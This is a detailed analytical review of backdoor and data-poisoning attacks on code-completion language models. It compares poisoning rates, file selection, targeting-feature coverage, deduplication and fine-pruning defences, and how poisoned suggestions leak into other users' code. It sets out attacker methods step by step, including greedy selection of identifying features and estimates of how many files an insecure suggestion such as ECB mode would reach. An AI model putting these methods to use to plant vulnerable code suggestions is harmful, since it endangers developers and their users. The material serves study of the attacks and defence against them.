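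Attacks that rely on harder rules need more poisoned data. The attack that required counting along a list of three to five words succeeded in at most 23.4% of completions when 2% of the data was poisoned, and 47% when 10% was poisoned.

Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues (2024), in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators*, also added increasing amounts of vulnerable code to the training data of several models. They found that success depended strongly on the poisoning rate and the model's architecture, but not on the type of vulnerability. The effect of the poisoning rate is consistent with the near-constant number of poisoned files, because adding poisoned files to a data set raises both their number and their share. The finding about vulnerability type conflicts with the large differences between baits that Aghakhani and Rubel found. However, the models and tasks were different, and a bait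 that is hard to plant in one system may not be hard to plant in another.

### The choice of files

Two poisoning sets of the same size can have very different effects. *Data-Efficient Backdoor Attacks on Code Models via Trigger-Neutralized Counterfactual Scoring*, from October 2026, compares choosing files at random with several ways of scoring the candidates, including a new one. The attacked model was usually CodeBERT, a fairly small model from 2020, and the tasks were detecting defects, recognising pairs of functions that do the same thing ("clones"), and repairing bugs.

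The paper gives shares, but the sizes of the training sets show how few examples were involved.

| Task and trigger | Poisoned examples | Random choice | New scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect detection, dead code | 21 | 60.6% (±7.0) | 70.7% (±5.0) |
| | 65 | 89.6% (±8.9) | 93.5% (±2.3) |
| | 109 | 92.9% (±12.1) | 97.3% (±0.7) |
| Clone detection, renamed function | 56 | 22.7% (±31.1) | 77.5% (±20.0) |
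| | 80 | 80.1% (±40.1) | 98.2% (±0.8) |
| | 104 | 97.2% (±5.3) | 94.3% (±7.1) |
| Code repair, dead code | 93 | 57.8% (±30.2) | 84.8% (±10.9) |
| | 116 | 97.9% (±1.4) | 98.7% (±1.1) |
| | 140 | 98.2% (±1.1) | 98.7% (±0.3) |

*Share of test inputs with the trigger that produced the attacker's chosen output, with the standard deviation between runs.*

The unpoisoned model already gave the attacker's answer in 56.7% of the defect tests and about 8% of the clone tests. With 21 poisoned examples, random selection raised the defect-detection figure by only about four percentage points, while the new method raised it by 14.

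In code repair, adding 23 randomly chosen examples made an unreliable attack work nearly every time. With slightly fewer examples, the results varied greatly between runs. The choice of files explains part of this variation, since the scoring method usually reduced it, but random differences in training must also contribute.

The new method beat random choice in all 15 code repair settings. In defect detection, it was the best of six methods in nine of the 15 settings, including one tie, although random choice once beat it by 84.3% to 71.9%. The older scoring methods, designed for images, were erratic on code. In clone detection, one of them reached 100% when the trigger was dead code but had almost no effect when the trigger was a rewritten number.

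The models were small, and the researchers leave code completion to future work. Still, the results are a reason to be cautious about any experiment that uses a single small poisoning set. Aghakhani and colleagues do not report repeating their attacks with a different set of ten base files, so the effect of that choice is unknown.

### Copies and varied files

Rubel and colleagues tested whether their attacks needed near-duplicate files. In their main experiments, they had made about 70 altered versions of each base file. For the comparison, they inserted each relevant function from the base files into a different ordinary file, keeping the poisoned share at 2%.

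| Attack and bait | Near-duplicates | Varied files |
|---|---|---|
| Copied token, path traversal | 5% and 66% | 8% and 64% |
| Copied token, too few hashing rounds | 0% and 68% | 0% and 54% |
| Mapped token, path traversal | 7% and 64% | 9% and 46% |
| Mapped token, unsafe data loading | 5% and 41% | 8% and 22% |
| Mapped token, ECB mode | 5% and 57% | 7% and 57% |
| Mapped token, missing certificate check | 5% and 17% | 6% and 7% |

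*Share of completions that contained the bait, without and with the notice. In the "mapped token" attacks, the token in the notice and the one in the bait are different but related.*

None of the six attacks improved with varied files, though one might expect better generalisation when the model can't rely on the details of 40 base files. One attack stayed the same, one lost two points, and the other four lost between 10 and 19. In five of the six, the bait also became slightly more common when the notice was absent.

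The researchers doubt that the missing duplicates caused the decline. Putting a function into an unrelated file produces odd combinations of code, and what a model learns from these may be less useful in normal files. The experiment therefore changed both how varied the files were and how natural they looked. It also did not vary the functions much. If they all came from the 40 base files, each must have appeared dozens of times in the poisoning set.

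Repetition can also help the model learn a rule. When many versions of a file differ only in the notice and the bait, only the notice can explain why the bait changes. In preliminary tests, the counting attack worked best with several poisoned files from each base file and less well when every file was unique. Variety may be more useful for a fixed bait in a natural trigger context, where the model has no relation between notice and bait to learn. No study covered here has tested this with equally natural files.

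### Removing duplicates as a defence

Many developers remove duplicate files before training, for reasons unrelated to security. This would have seriously weakened the poisoning sets that Aghakhani and colleagues used. Two of their attacks relied on identical copies, so removing exact duplicates would have reduced 160 poisoned files to ten. The copies in the masked attack differed by a word, so removing them would have required a filter for near-duplicates. The researchers did remove duplicates from their own corpus, but only before they added the poisoned files.

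It is unclear whether the remaining ten files would have been enough. The closest evidence is a test of fine-pruning, a defence that disables neurons rarely active on clean data and then trains the model further. After three passes over 10,000 clean files, the success rate of the simplest attack on path traversal fell from 80% to 70%. When ten of the 10,000 files were poisoned, the rate stayed at 80%. Ten files could therefore maintain an association the model had already learned, but planting a new one may take more.

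Filtering near-duplicates also forces the attacker to find more base files, which can be scarce. After setting aside the test files, Aghakhani and colleagues had only 48 files that used the secure path traversal call. They had 822 for unsafe data loading, so the filter would restrict some attacks much more than others.

The results with varied files show that filtering alone is not enough. An attack whose success rate falls from 66% to 64% is almost as dangerous as before, and after a fall from 41% to 22%, roughly one suggestion in five is still insecure. A filter that compares individual functions might catch files that share code but differ elsewhere, but it would also remove a good deal of legitimate code, because programmers often copy functions.

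### Why more training can weaken the attack

The path traversal attacks by Aghakhani and colleagues weakened with longer training, even those with nothing to copy. Between the second and tenth pass, the plainest attack's success rate fell from 72.5% to 45%, and the docstring attack's fell just as far, from 77.5% to 50%. (Elsewhere the paper gives 80% for the plainest attack after the second pass, a difference of three prompts.)

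Memorisation could explain this. After ten passes, the model had trained on each of the ten altered base files 160 times. Once it can recognise those files and predict the bait in them, further training on them changes it little. The secure calls in the clean files, which it has trained on far less often, can still push it towards the secure completion everywhere else. The model would then keep suggesting the bait in the poisoned files but suggest it less and less in unseen ones.

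Some of the evidence fits this account. Larger models tend to memorise more easily, and the plainest attack quickly became less successful against the version with 2.7 billion parameters. Its success rate, averaged over the four baits, fell from 40.63% after one pass to 28.75% after three. Fine-pruning followed by ten passes over clean files reduced path traversal success by 25 percentage points, about as much as eight more passes over the poisoned training set did. One would expect similar reductions if the poisoned files had stopped having much effect.

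Aghakhani and colleagues use memorisation to explain why the attack still worked with a larger training set, since large models can remember rare examples. The two explanations are compatible, because a model can remember ten files perfectly but apply them less often elsewhere. But the researchers don't report how often the model suggested the bait in the poisoned files after each pass, so memorisation remains a guess. The decline might also be a side effect of fine-tuning. In most runs where Clarke and colleagues updated all of a model's weights, its German answers disappeared in later passes, although it had trained on thousands of different lists. When they trained only a small set of added weights, the model learned the behaviour.

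Unsafe data loading would be a good bait for testing this, because it has enough suitable base files. A tester could make 160 poisoned files from ten base files and another 160 from 160 base files, train a model on each set, and measure the attack's success in both poisoned and unseen files after every pass. If memorisation is the cause, the model trained on ten base files should keep suggesting the bait in its poisoned files while the attack's success in unseen files falls. That success should fall more slowly for the model trained on 160 base files. The tester would need to repeat this with several random selections of base files, since a single set of ten could be unusually good or bad.

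## How many target files an attacker can reach

A targeting feature can only work in files that contain it. If half of a victim's files lack it, a model that detects the feature perfectly will still treat those files like anyone else's.

### Coverage and false positives

For a set of targeting features,

target-file coverage = (target files that contain at least one of the features) / (all target files).

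For a single feature,

false-positive rate = (files outside the target that contain it) / (all files outside the target).

A file that contains two features counts only once, so the coverage of a set of features is usually less than the sum of their individual coverages. The set's false-positive rate is between the highest individual rate and the sum of the rates. Nobody can check every file outside the target, so attackers and testers have to estimate false positives from a sample.

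Coverage is informative only if the target is defined independently of the feature used to identify it. In the experiments by Rubel and colleagues, the victims were any developers working on files with a certain licence notice, so the notice covered 100% of the target files by definition. For a particular repository or company, coverage has to be measured, and Schuster and colleagues are the main source of such measurements.

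### Why features must appear near the top of a file

Schuster and colleagues took candidate features only from the first 15% of lines in each target file, because their completion models read only the text before the cursor. If a trigger context is equally likely to occur on any line, it comes after such a feature at least 85% of the time.

A feature can also be too far above the cursor for the model to read. A model with a 2,048-token context window, like those that Rubel and colleagues tested, can read roughly 200 lines if a line averages ten tokens. In a 500-line file with a licence notice at the top, the notice would be within the context window at only about 40% of cursor positions, yet the file would still count as covered. Rubel and colleagues expect this problem to fade as context windows grow, which would bring the number of files the attacker can affect closer to the number her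 features cover.

The published coverage figures may also be slightly too high, because Schuster and colleagues define a feature as covering any file it occurs in, even if it isn't near the top. A module name that one file imports on line 3 and another mentions only on its last line could therefore count for both.

### How the attacker selects features

The attacker first collects every name in the top 15% of each of the target's files, except the programming language's keywords. She also collects every block of one to five complete lines there. In a 200-line file, the top 15% is 30 lines, which contain 140 such blocks. She leaves out comment lines for models like Pythia, which do not take comments as input.

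Most of these candidates are useless because they occur in everybody's code. To remove them, Schuster and colleagues compared the candidates with randomly chosen files from outside the target, which they call negative examples, and discarded any candidate that appeared in even one. They used 200 negative examples or five times the number of target files, whichever was larger. If a candidate has a false-positive rate of *q*, it survives *m* negative examples with probability

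(1 − *q*)^*m*.

With 200 negative examples, a line found in 10% of files has practically no chance of surviving the filter. A candidate found in 1% of files survives 13% of the time, and one found in 0.1% of files survives 82% of the time. For a target with 94 files, the attacker would use 470 negative examples, and the last two figures would fall to 0.9% and 62%. The filter therefore reliably removes common text, but whether it removes rarer text depends partly on chance. Since there are many candidates, some with a false-positive rate near 1% may well pass a 200-file filter.

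The attacker then builds her set greedily, choosing at each step the feature that covers the most remaining files. She stops when no other feature would add more than three files. Suppose a repository has 20 files and three features have passed the filter. Feature A covers files 1 to 11, B covers files 8 to 16, and C covers files 17 to 19.

| Step | New files from A | New files from B | New files from C | Decision |
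|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 3 | Take A |
| 2 | – | 5 | 3 | Take B |
| 3 | – | – | 3 | Stop |

Features A and B together cover 16 of the 20 files, or 80%. Feature C would have raised coverage to 95%, but it adds only three files and the rule requires more than three. File 20 contains none of the features, so the attacker can't reach it. The rule matters most in small repositories because the threshold is a number of files, not a percentage. Three files are 15% of this repository but about 3% of one with 94 files.

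Greedy selection is quick but does not always find the best set of features. Suppose a repository has 20 files, and one feature covers files 4 to 17, another covers files 1 to 10 and a third covers files 11 to 20. The method takes the first feature because it covers 14 files. Each of the others would then add only three, so the method stops at 70% coverage, although the second and third together cover the whole repository.

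Schuster and colleagues also tried searching for combinations of features. Two lines that are each fairly common may rarely occur together, so the pair could identify a target that neither line identifies alone. They trained a decision tree to distinguish the target's files from other files and took the combinations from its branches. For the repositories in their test data, this worked no better than choosing single features.

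### Coverage in more than 200 repositories

Schuster and colleagues ran the simple method on every test repository with more than ten files, over 200 in total. The median repository had 35 files and the average was 94. They allowed at most four features per repository and reported how often three were enough to cover more than half the files.

| Features allowed | Without comments | With comments |
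|---|---|---|
| Names and code spans | 50% of repositories | 60% of repositories |
| Code spans only | About 30% | About 40% |

The share of files an attacker can reach varies greatly between repositories. In vj4, two features cover 77% of the files. In Sugar Tensor, a library that makes TensorFlow easier to use, a single line giving the author's e-mail address covers 92%. But when the attacker could not use comments, no three features together covered most of the files in half of the repositories.

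These figures are less favourable to the attacker than the summary in the paper's main text, where Schuster and colleagues write that "for most repositories" the method finds one to three features with very high coverage. Their appendix supports only the weaker claim that, with comments allowed, three features reach over half the files in most repositories, a threshold well below the 77% and 92% in the two examples.

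False positives were rare. For each repository, the researchers drew 1,000 other repositories at random, took one file from each, and counted the files that contained any of the selected features. The rate was almost always below 1%, and no file matched for vj4 or Sugar Tensor. If the 1,000 files were independent, zero matches would still be compatible with a true rate of up to 0.3%. But they were not fully independent, because the test data held only 300 repositories, so 1,000 random draws would include about 290 different ones, most of them several times.

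### Names reach more files than exact lines

A file that contains a code span also contains every name in that span. A name therefore covers at least as many files as any code span that includes it, and its false-positive rate is at least as high. The name usually covers more files, because programmers use the same name in many different lines.

In the table, an attacker who avoids names can reach over half the files with three features in fewer repositories. Without comments, the share of such repositories drops from 50% to about 30%, a loss of two in five. With comments, the loss is one in three. The table does not show how far coverage falls within a single repository, so a fall from 95% to 55% would not count as a loss even though a fall from 51% to 49% would.

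Code spans may cover fewer files than a name, but they work without the model generalising beyond the copied lines, and there is little evidence that models generalise this way from names. Suppose a name covers 77% of a target's files and the best code spans cover 45%. The name is the better choice only if its success rate in covered files is at least 58% of the code spans' rate, since 0.45/0.77 = 0.58. If the model memorises the copied lines but learns nothing about the name, the attack covers fewer files but still works in those that repeat one of the lines.

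The two features for vj4 are the module names `vj4` and `vj4.util`. Any file that contains the text `vj4.util` also contains `vj4`, so if the selection program had matched plain text, `vj4.util` would have covered no new files and the method would not have chosen it. The program presumably treated them as separate names, one for files that import from the main module and one for files that import from its utilities. A text-based model might not separate them this way. The attacker needs both features unless the model learns to respond to `vj4` wherever those characters appear.

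An exact line can reach more of a target's files than a name can when developers paste the same header into every file, as in Sugar Tensor. Aghakhani and colleagues later used Sugar Tensor's author line as the only targeting feature in one version of their path traversal attack. They assumed that the victim's code contained the line, so they tested how the model responded to it, not how many of a real developer's files would contain it.

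A feature can also be a formatting style, as in *Poison with Style*. The style runs through the whole file, so it matters less where in the file the programmer is working. The researchers read the contribution guidelines of the 100 most popular Python repositories on GitHub, excluding those without code or closed to contributions, and found that 68% explicitly enforce a code style. If an automatic formatter processes every file in a project, an attacker should be able to reach nearly all of them without searching for features. But many unrelated projects use the same formatter, so style is a poor way to single out one project.

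### Published attacks used favourable targets

Schuster and colleagues tested their attacks on repositories with distinctive features rather than on a random selection. They required that at most three features cover at least 75% of the target's files and that these features occur in fewer than 5% of other files. The slides for their conference talk describe the targets as ten repositories chosen because they had "uniquely identifying features".

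Many repositories would fail this test. Three features covered over half of the files in only 50% of repositories without comments and 60% with them, so the shares where three features cover 75% of the files cannot exceed these figures. The paper does not report those shares.

The selection was reasonable for a first demonstration, since an attacker can also pick targets that are easy to identify, but a developer cannot assume that the published results apply to a particular project. The success rates also do not account for poor coverage, because Schuster and colleagues placed the trigger context only in target files that contained a feature. Targeted data poisoning of GPT-2 made the model suggest ECB first in 49.5% of test files, but that figure excludes the uncovered files. It is also an average over only three repositories, because the researchers divided nine targets among three baits.

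Coverage might affect the success rate too. When one line identifies nearly every file in a repository, the model can learn the same association from all the insecure examples. A repository with a different header in each folder requires more features, which leaves the model with fewer examples of each.

### How the examples are divided among features

Each insecure example contains one targeting feature, which Schuster and colleagues drew at random. The chance of drawing a feature was proportional to the number of target files that contained it. If *nᵢ* is that number for feature *i*, and the poisoning set has *B* insecure examples, the expected number of examples for the feature is

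*B* × *nᵢ* / (sum of *n* over all selected features).

In the invented 20-file repository, feature A occurs in 11 files and feature B in nine. With 800 insecure examples, A gets about 440 and B about 360. If the attacker also included feature C, which occurs in three files, the split would be roughly 383 for A, 313 for B and 104 for C. She would gain three files, but A and B would each lose about 13% of their examples.

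The formula counts twice any file that contains two features. Feature B gets 45% of the examples in the two-feature set, although only five of the 16 covered files contain B alone. This may not be wasteful, because files 8 to 11 contain both features, which gives the model two chances to recognise each of them.

Name features divide the examples further among the lines that contain the name. If 360 examples use one name and 60 lines in the target contain it, each line appears in only about six examples.

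Schuster and colleagues do not report success rates by number of features, so it is unknown how many features an attacker can target effectively with one poisoning set. In the later copying attack by Rubel and colleagues, the smallest poisoning set failed to link the path traversal bait to a notice, while one five times as large succeeded. Dividing a fixed set of insecure examples among many features could also leave too few for each. The comparison is loose because the copying attack was harder to learn and the models were different, but it suggests that using many small features to reach high coverage could lower the success rate.

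The attacker can make the poisoning set larger, but 800 poisoned files are already conspicuous if she keeps them in one repository. Schuster and colleagues estimate that these files contain about 180,000 lines of code, and that only 1.5% of repositories have more or bigger files. Developers cannot simply drop repositories of that size, because those with more than 180,000 lines supplied about 42% of the code in the training corpus.

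### From coverage to affected files

High coverage does not mean that the attack will affect many files. The model can suggest the bait only where a programmer reaches the trigger context, and most files never call for an encryption mode. The expected number of target files in which the bait is the first suggestion, or *reach*, is approximately

reach = files × coverage × share with the trigger context × success rate.

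Take a target of 94 files, the average in the coverage measurements, and give it vj4's coverage of 77%. Assume that 5% of the covered files contain the trigger context, and use the 49.5% success rate for ECB with data poisoning. Then

94 × 0.77 × 0.05 × 0.495 ≈ 1.8.

The features cover about 72 files, but the attack is expected to affect fewer than two. (The clean model never ranked ECB first in these tests, so there is no baseline to subtract. For other baits there might be.)

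| Change to the example | Expected files affected |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Coverage of 92%, as in Sugar Tensor | 2.1 |
| Success rate of 73.6%, as in model poisoning | 2.7 |
| Trigger context in 1% of files | 0.4 |
| Trigger context in 20% of files | 7.2 |

The share of files with the trigger context matters most here because it can vary widely. For encryption modes, 5% is probably too high. Schuster and colleagues found code that selects an AES mode in only 2% of the repositories in their training corpus, and the share of files may be even lower because a repository may keep all its encryption in one file. A bait for a more common task, such as opening a file or querying a database, would reach many more files.

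The formula also treats coverage and the trigger context as unrelated, but they may be related. Encryption code often sits in a small helper file that imports little from the rest of the project. If a target has only one such file, the attack depends on whether that file contains a feature, which is hard to predict from an overall coverage of 77% or 92%. An attacker who can read the target's code would check this directly, but she would learn less about encryption code that the developers haven't written yet.

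Reaching only one or two files can still be enough, since a single weak file may expose the whole program. If four covered files contain the trigger context, each with a 49.5% chance of an insecure first suggestion, and the results are independent, the chance of an insecure first suggestion in at least one file is 1 − (1 − 0.495)⁴, or 93%. But the results are probably correlated, because a model that fails to detect a feature in one file is likely to miss it in the next.

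An attacker can also reach more files when the target is larger. For example, a company might have 500 repositories, with the same copyright line in 90% of its files. If 2% of the repositories each have one file that sets an encryption mode, there are ten such files. About nine would contain the line, and the bait would rank first in four or five of them. This estimate uses the success rate from attacks on single repositories, which may not hold for a whole company.

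None of these figures counts actual vulnerabilities, because the programmer still has to accept the suggestion. Rubel and colleagues point out that, even then, many of the weaknesses they studied are exploitable only if an outsider can also control the data that reaches the insecure code.

### Whether the features will still be there

The attacker measures coverage in existing files but needs it in files the victim has not yet written. Schuster and colleagues assume that new files will contain the same features as existing ones. This is reasonable, since a developer who has put the same import in 70 files will probably put it in the next one, but they did not test the assumption.

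Research on how long code survives gives some indirect evidence. *Software evolution* (Spinellis, Louridas and Kechagia, 2021) tracked individual lines and tokens in 89 long-running open-source projects. A line counted as gone when somebody deleted it or changed anything in it except blank space, which is the sort of change that would break a code span. In the typical project, half the lines lasted at least 2.37 years and half the tokens at least 2.93 years. Tokens last longer because changing one token counts as the end of the line but not of the other tokens in it. By this measure, names should outlast the exact lines around them, though not by much.

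New lines were the most likely to change. Spinellis and colleagues modelled the share of lines that survive to age *t* as

*S*(*t*) = exp(−λ*t*^α),

where a value of α below 1 means that the risk falls as a line gets older. The median α across projects was 0.52. Combining it with the median lifespan of 2.37 years gives a rough estimate that 64% of new lines survive their first year unchanged. A line that has already lasted three years has about an 88% chance of lasting another. An attacker would therefore do better with text that has been in the target for years than with text its developers added last month.

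Imports seem to last especially long. Gurov (2026), in *Code Lifespan Survival Analysis (CLSA)*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 TypeScript repositories and found that more than half were never deleted during the period he observed. Import and export lines lasted longest, with a risk of deletion about a third lower than that of lines such as `if` and `for` statements. However, Gurov did not count an edited line as deleted, so a line could count as surviving even after losing the name the attacker relied on. He also excluded comments, including licence notices and author lines written as comments. The repository a line belonged to predicted its survival better than any property of the line, so averages are a weak guide to a particular target.

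Both studies follow existing lines, but the attacker needs to know what developers will put in new files, which may be different. For example, a company may adopt a new licence header for new files and leave the old one in existing files, so the old header would no longer appear in the code the attacker hopes to influence. A targeting feature is also a single piece of text repeated in many files, and developers often change all the copies at once. If the vj4 developers renamed their main module, the coverage of its old name could drop from most of the repository to nothing. Overlapping features offer some protection. In the 20-file example, losing feature B would leave files 8 to 11 covered by A, but files 12 to 16 would have no feature.

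Measuring how much coverage survives would not require training a model. A tester could select features from each of the 200 repositories as they stood on a past date, then count how many of the files added in the following year contain at least one of those features.

### Searching the training data for one's own features

Features that are useful to the attacker also make the attack easier to detect, because text that is frequent in one company's files and rare elsewhere has little reason to appear in hundreds of files from strangers. Schuster and colleagues suggest that a potential victim could extract her own features with the attacker's method and then look for training files that contain them. They expect this to be effective because the features often identify the target uniquely, but they did not test it.

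A simpler check using MOSS, a program for detecting copied code, failed. MOSS matched an average of 42 lines between five targets' files and the poisoning sets aimed at them, and 46 lines between the same targets' files and randomly chosen training files. A poisoned file is mostly somebody else's ordinary code, so a general measure of similarity has almost nothing to detect, and a search has to look for the few lines that matter.

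How useful such a search is depends on the false-positive rate. If a corpus of *M* files from outside the target contains *P* poisoned files with the feature, and *q* is the feature's false-positive rate in ordinary files, the share of matches that are poisoned is about

*P* / (*P* + *qM*).

With 800 such poisoned files among 250,000 others, a feature with a false-positive rate of 0.1% gives about 1,050 matches, three-quarters of them poisoned. At a rate of 1%, there are about 3,300 matches, and only a quarter are poisoned. The defender can narrow them down by looking for files in which a security-sensitive choice also appears soon after the feature. She should expect some unpoisoned matches from copies of her own code, since other developers may have forked her repository or included her library in their own repositories.

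She should also search for parts of a feature. In the copying attacks by Rubel and colleagues, the poisoned files contained a licence or copyright notice, usually with one token replaced. A search for the complete notice would have missed most of these files, but a search for the unchanged parts would still have matched.

Removing the matches would leave the attacker's secure examples behind, because they do not contain the feature. These examples would not harm the victim, since they teach the model to suggest the secure option.

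Schuster and colleagues do not expect the defence to work for everyone. Each repository, company or developer needs a separate search, and whoever assembles the training data does not know all the possible targets in advance, many of which are private. A company that wanted protection would have to give the model's developer a list of its most distinctive names and lines, or get access to the training corpus and run the search itself. This may be worthwhile for a few organisations with good reason to expect an attack.

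## How broad triggers spill over to other users' files

A trigger that matches many of the victim's files often matches other people's files too. Leakage, the rise in bait suggestions outside the target, can happen in two ways. An outside file may contain the targeting feature, so the model suggests the bait as the attacker intended, but in the wrong person's code. Or the model may suggest the bait in files without the feature because it has learned the trigger condition poorly.

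Take all outside files with the trigger context. If *f* is the share of them that contain a targeting feature, *s* the success rate in those files and *u* the rate in the rest, then

outside success rate = *fs* + (1 − *f*)*u*.

A rarer feature lowers *f*, while better training lowers *u*. An attack can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Three kinds of breadth

An attack can be broad because its trigger context is common, because its targeting feature is common, or because it uses several features together.

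A common trigger context gives the bait more places to appear. Aghakhani and colleagues found the secure call for rendering web pages in 0.58% of about 230,000 Python files, the one for loading data in 0.37%, a suitable database query in 0.11% and the secure path traversal call in 0.04%. These shares depend heavily on the collection. Yan and colleagues found the same page-rendering function in only 0.12% of 432,242 files. If each trigger context is equally common inside and outside the target, choosing one that is ten times as common affects ten times as many files in both places. The attacker reaches more of the victim's code without losing precision, but also harms ten times as many bystanders.

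A common targeting feature may cover more of the target, but it also raises *f*, so a larger share of the affected files belongs to other people. Adding more features has a similar effect. Suppose 50 target files and 10,000 outside files contain the trigger context. An extra feature that covers five more target files and another 1% of the outside files adds 100 files that the attacker doesn't want to affect. Requiring two features to appear in the same file reduces this spillover, but also covers less of the target. For example, two independent features that each occur in 1% of files occur together in only 0.01%.

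A feature's frequency in all files can be a poor guide to *f*, which concerns only files with the trigger context. For basicRAT, Schuster and colleagues multiplied the frequency of their targeting feature (0.1%) by the share of repositories that choose an AES mode (2%), and estimated that the feature would identify about two outside files with the trigger context per 100,000 repositories. This multiplication is valid only if having the feature and choosing an AES mode are independent.

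Imports often fail to distinguish a targeted user from others who reach the trigger context. In the data that Aghakhani and colleagues collected, 77 of the 88 files with the path traversal context imported something from Flask with "send" in its name, and 92% of the files that loaded data safely imported the `yaml` library. Either import would be rare in a random sample of Python files, but nearly everyone who reaches the corresponding trigger context has it.

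### From one licence line to every copyright notice

Rubel and colleagues measured how often their licence and copyright notices occur in a large public collection of Python code. The most common notice was in about 70 times as many files as the rarest. The last two columns below show the results of applying these frequencies to an invented case with 50 target files and 10,000 outside files that have the trigger context. In that case, every target file has the notice, the attack succeeds in 65% of files with the notice, and the model never suggests the bait in files without it.

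| Targeting feature | Share of all files | Outside files affected | Share of affected files in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice beginning "Copyright (c)" | 9% | 585 | 5% |
| Apache licence | 8.24% | 536 | 6% |
| MIT licence | 1.49% | 97 | 25% |
| One line naming the GPL, version 3 | 0.13% | 8 | 79% |

Even a model that has learned the condition perfectly would mostly affect strangers if the feature were an Apache licence.

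These frequencies are rough. The collection favours code under permissive licences, as the researchers point out, so the Apache and MIT licences are probably less common in code generally, and the GPL line more common. The 9% counts every notice that begins "Copyright (c)", but the notice in the experiment was dated 2023 and the collection dates from 2021. The 9% is about right if the model learned only the opening words, but much too high if it also learned the date. The researchers did not test notices from other years.

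Common text may also be harder for a model to use. In early tests, the copying attack performed poorly, especially with very common comments. Rubel and colleagues suspect that pre-trained models have learned to ignore comments that recur in the same form, such as licence texts. This is plausible, because a notice that appears above every kind of code is of little use for predicting what follows.

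Their later results show no simple relation between how common a notice is and whether the attack succeeds. After they changed how they made the poisoned files, the attacks with the two most common notices worked well in the smallest model, while the one with the rarer MIT licence failed. But each notice had a different bait, and the SQL injection bait used with the MIT licence may have been hard to plant. Testing whether frequency affects success would require pairing one bait with several notices of different frequencies.

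### Leakage in the targeted attacks of 2020

Schuster and colleagues tested their targeted attacks on two groups of files, one from the target and one without any of the targeting features. The second group therefore measures *u* alone. The table gives the share of files in which GPT-2 suggested the bait first, before and after the attack.

| Attack and bait | Target files | Files without a targeting feature |
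|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, ECB mode | 0% to 49.5% | 0% to 22.0% |
| Data poisoning, old SSL version | 3.3% to 46.3% | 3.7% to 25.0% |
| Data poisoning, too few rounds | 0% to 37.7% | 0.3% to 25.4% |
| Model poisoning, ECB mode | 0% to 73.6% | 0% to 0.3% |
| Model poisoning, old SSL version | 3.4% to 69.6% | 3.0% to 0.8% |
| Model poisoning, too few rounds | 0.8% to 71.5% | 0.4% to 0.1% |

With data poisoning, the model ranked the bait first only about one and a half to just over two times as often in the target's files as in others. Its average confidence in the bait differed even less. For the low number of rounds, it was 39.8% in the target's files and 36.8% in the others, so by this measure the attack affected other users' files almost as much as the target's.

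Model poisoning was far more precise. Outside the target, the poisoned model suggested the insecure old SSL version and low number of rounds less often than the clean model did. Schuster and colleagues describe this as immunising the model in other people's files. The clean model never ranked ECB first, so poisoning could not make that happen less often.

The comparison between data poisoning and model poisoning is not entirely fair. The data poisoning rates come from fewer repositories, and each data-poisoned model had to learn three attacks at once, one per bait, whereas the researchers ran the model poisoning attacks separately.

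Checking only the model's first suggestion can also miss leakage. After the SSL data-poisoning attack on Pythia, the bait was the first suggestion in 11.7% of files without a feature, but it was among the top five in 73.4%, up from zero. With model poisoning, the figures were 3.3% and 47.3%. In the Remi case study, the old SSL version entered GPT-2's top five in two of the four outside files, even though average confidence in it fell from 12.4% to 0.7%. Schuster and colleagues argue that an outdated option low on the list neither makes the model less useful nor arouses suspicion. A developer who knows the old name could still pick it.

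### How secure examples teach the condition

To see what the secure examples in the poisoning set do, imagine a model that cannot detect the targeting feature at all. If the corpus contains *B* insecure examples, *G* secure ones and *N* ordinary files with the secure choice, such a model fits the data best by giving the bait a probability of

*B* / (*B* + *G* + *N*)

in every file. For data poisoning of GPT-2, *B* and *G* were both 3,000. Few ordinary files choose an encryption mode, so for ECB the result is just under 50%. A model that detects the feature perfectly would give the bait 100% in the target and 0% elsewhere.

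Schuster and colleagues came close to testing the first case. In an untargeted experiment, they balanced insecure and secure examples with no feature to tell them apart, and the model's confidence in the bait stayed around 50%.

The gap between a model's confidence in the bait inside and outside the target is therefore a rough measure of how well it has learned the condition. The gap would be zero for a model that ignores the feature and 100 points for one that follows it perfectly. With data poisoning, it was 16.7 points for ECB, 13.1 for the old SSL version and 3.0 for the low number of rounds. With model poisoning, it was between 66 and 73 points for all three. The data-poisoned models had become more confident in the bait, but had only begun to learn to limit it to the target.

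One likely reason is that the condition matters little in ordinary training. A model that always gives the bait a 50% probability has an average penalty of ln 2, or about 0.69, on that one choice, and learning the condition removes it. But the model also has to predict every other token in every file, and the poisoned files averaged about 225 lines. When Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained model, they scored it only on the choices that mattered to the attacker, so nearly all of the training signal favoured learning the condition.

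The number of training passes may also matter. GPT-2 was trained for one pass over the poisoned corpus, but for five passes over the poisoning set during fine-tuning. Pythia was trained for 30 passes over its corpus, and its data poisoning result for SSL was much better targeted than any of GPT-2's, at 96.7% in the target and 11.7% outside. Pythia is a different kind of model, so this comparison is only suggestive.

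A later experiment by Yan and colleagues supports this. They used an arbitrary import as the targeting feature. Between the first and third pass, insecure completions without the import fell from 78 to 20 out of 400, while those with it rose slightly, from 149 to 161.

Rubel and colleagues found that a small poisoning set can also increase leakage, in both their path traversal and SQL injection attacks. For their smallest model, the table shows the share of prompts *without* the notice that led to at least one insecure completion out of ten.

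| Bait | Clean data | 0.2% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 18% | 36% | 17% | 15% |
| SQL injection | 17% | 42% | 28% | 19% |
| Too few hashing rounds | 3% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

For SQL injection, leakage nearly disappeared with more poisoned files, although the model never learned to respond to the notice. The files hid part of the bait behind random text, so fitting them more closely may have made the model less likely to write the real bait anywhere.

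None of these experiments isolates the cause of GPT-2's leakage. A tester could train the model on the same poisoned corpus for one, five and 30 passes and measure the rates for both groups of files each time. If the number of passes explains the leakage, the gap between the two rates should widen as the passes increase.

### Most affected files can belong to strangers

Leakage of 22.0% sounds moderate next to a success rate of 49.5%, but there are usually many more files outside a target than in it. If *T* target files and *N* outside files have the trigger context, the share of affected files that belong to the target is

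*Ts* / (*Ts* + *Nu*).

This version ignores outside files that happen to contain a feature. With 50 target files and 10,000 outside files, the GPT-2 results give:

| Attack and bait | Target files affected | Outside files affected | Share in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning, ECB mode | 25 | 2,200 | 1.1% |
| Data poisoning, old SSL version | 23 | 2,500 | 0.9% |
| Data poisoning, too few rounds | 19 | 2,540 | 0.7% |
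| Model poisoning, ECB mode | 37 | 30 | 55% |
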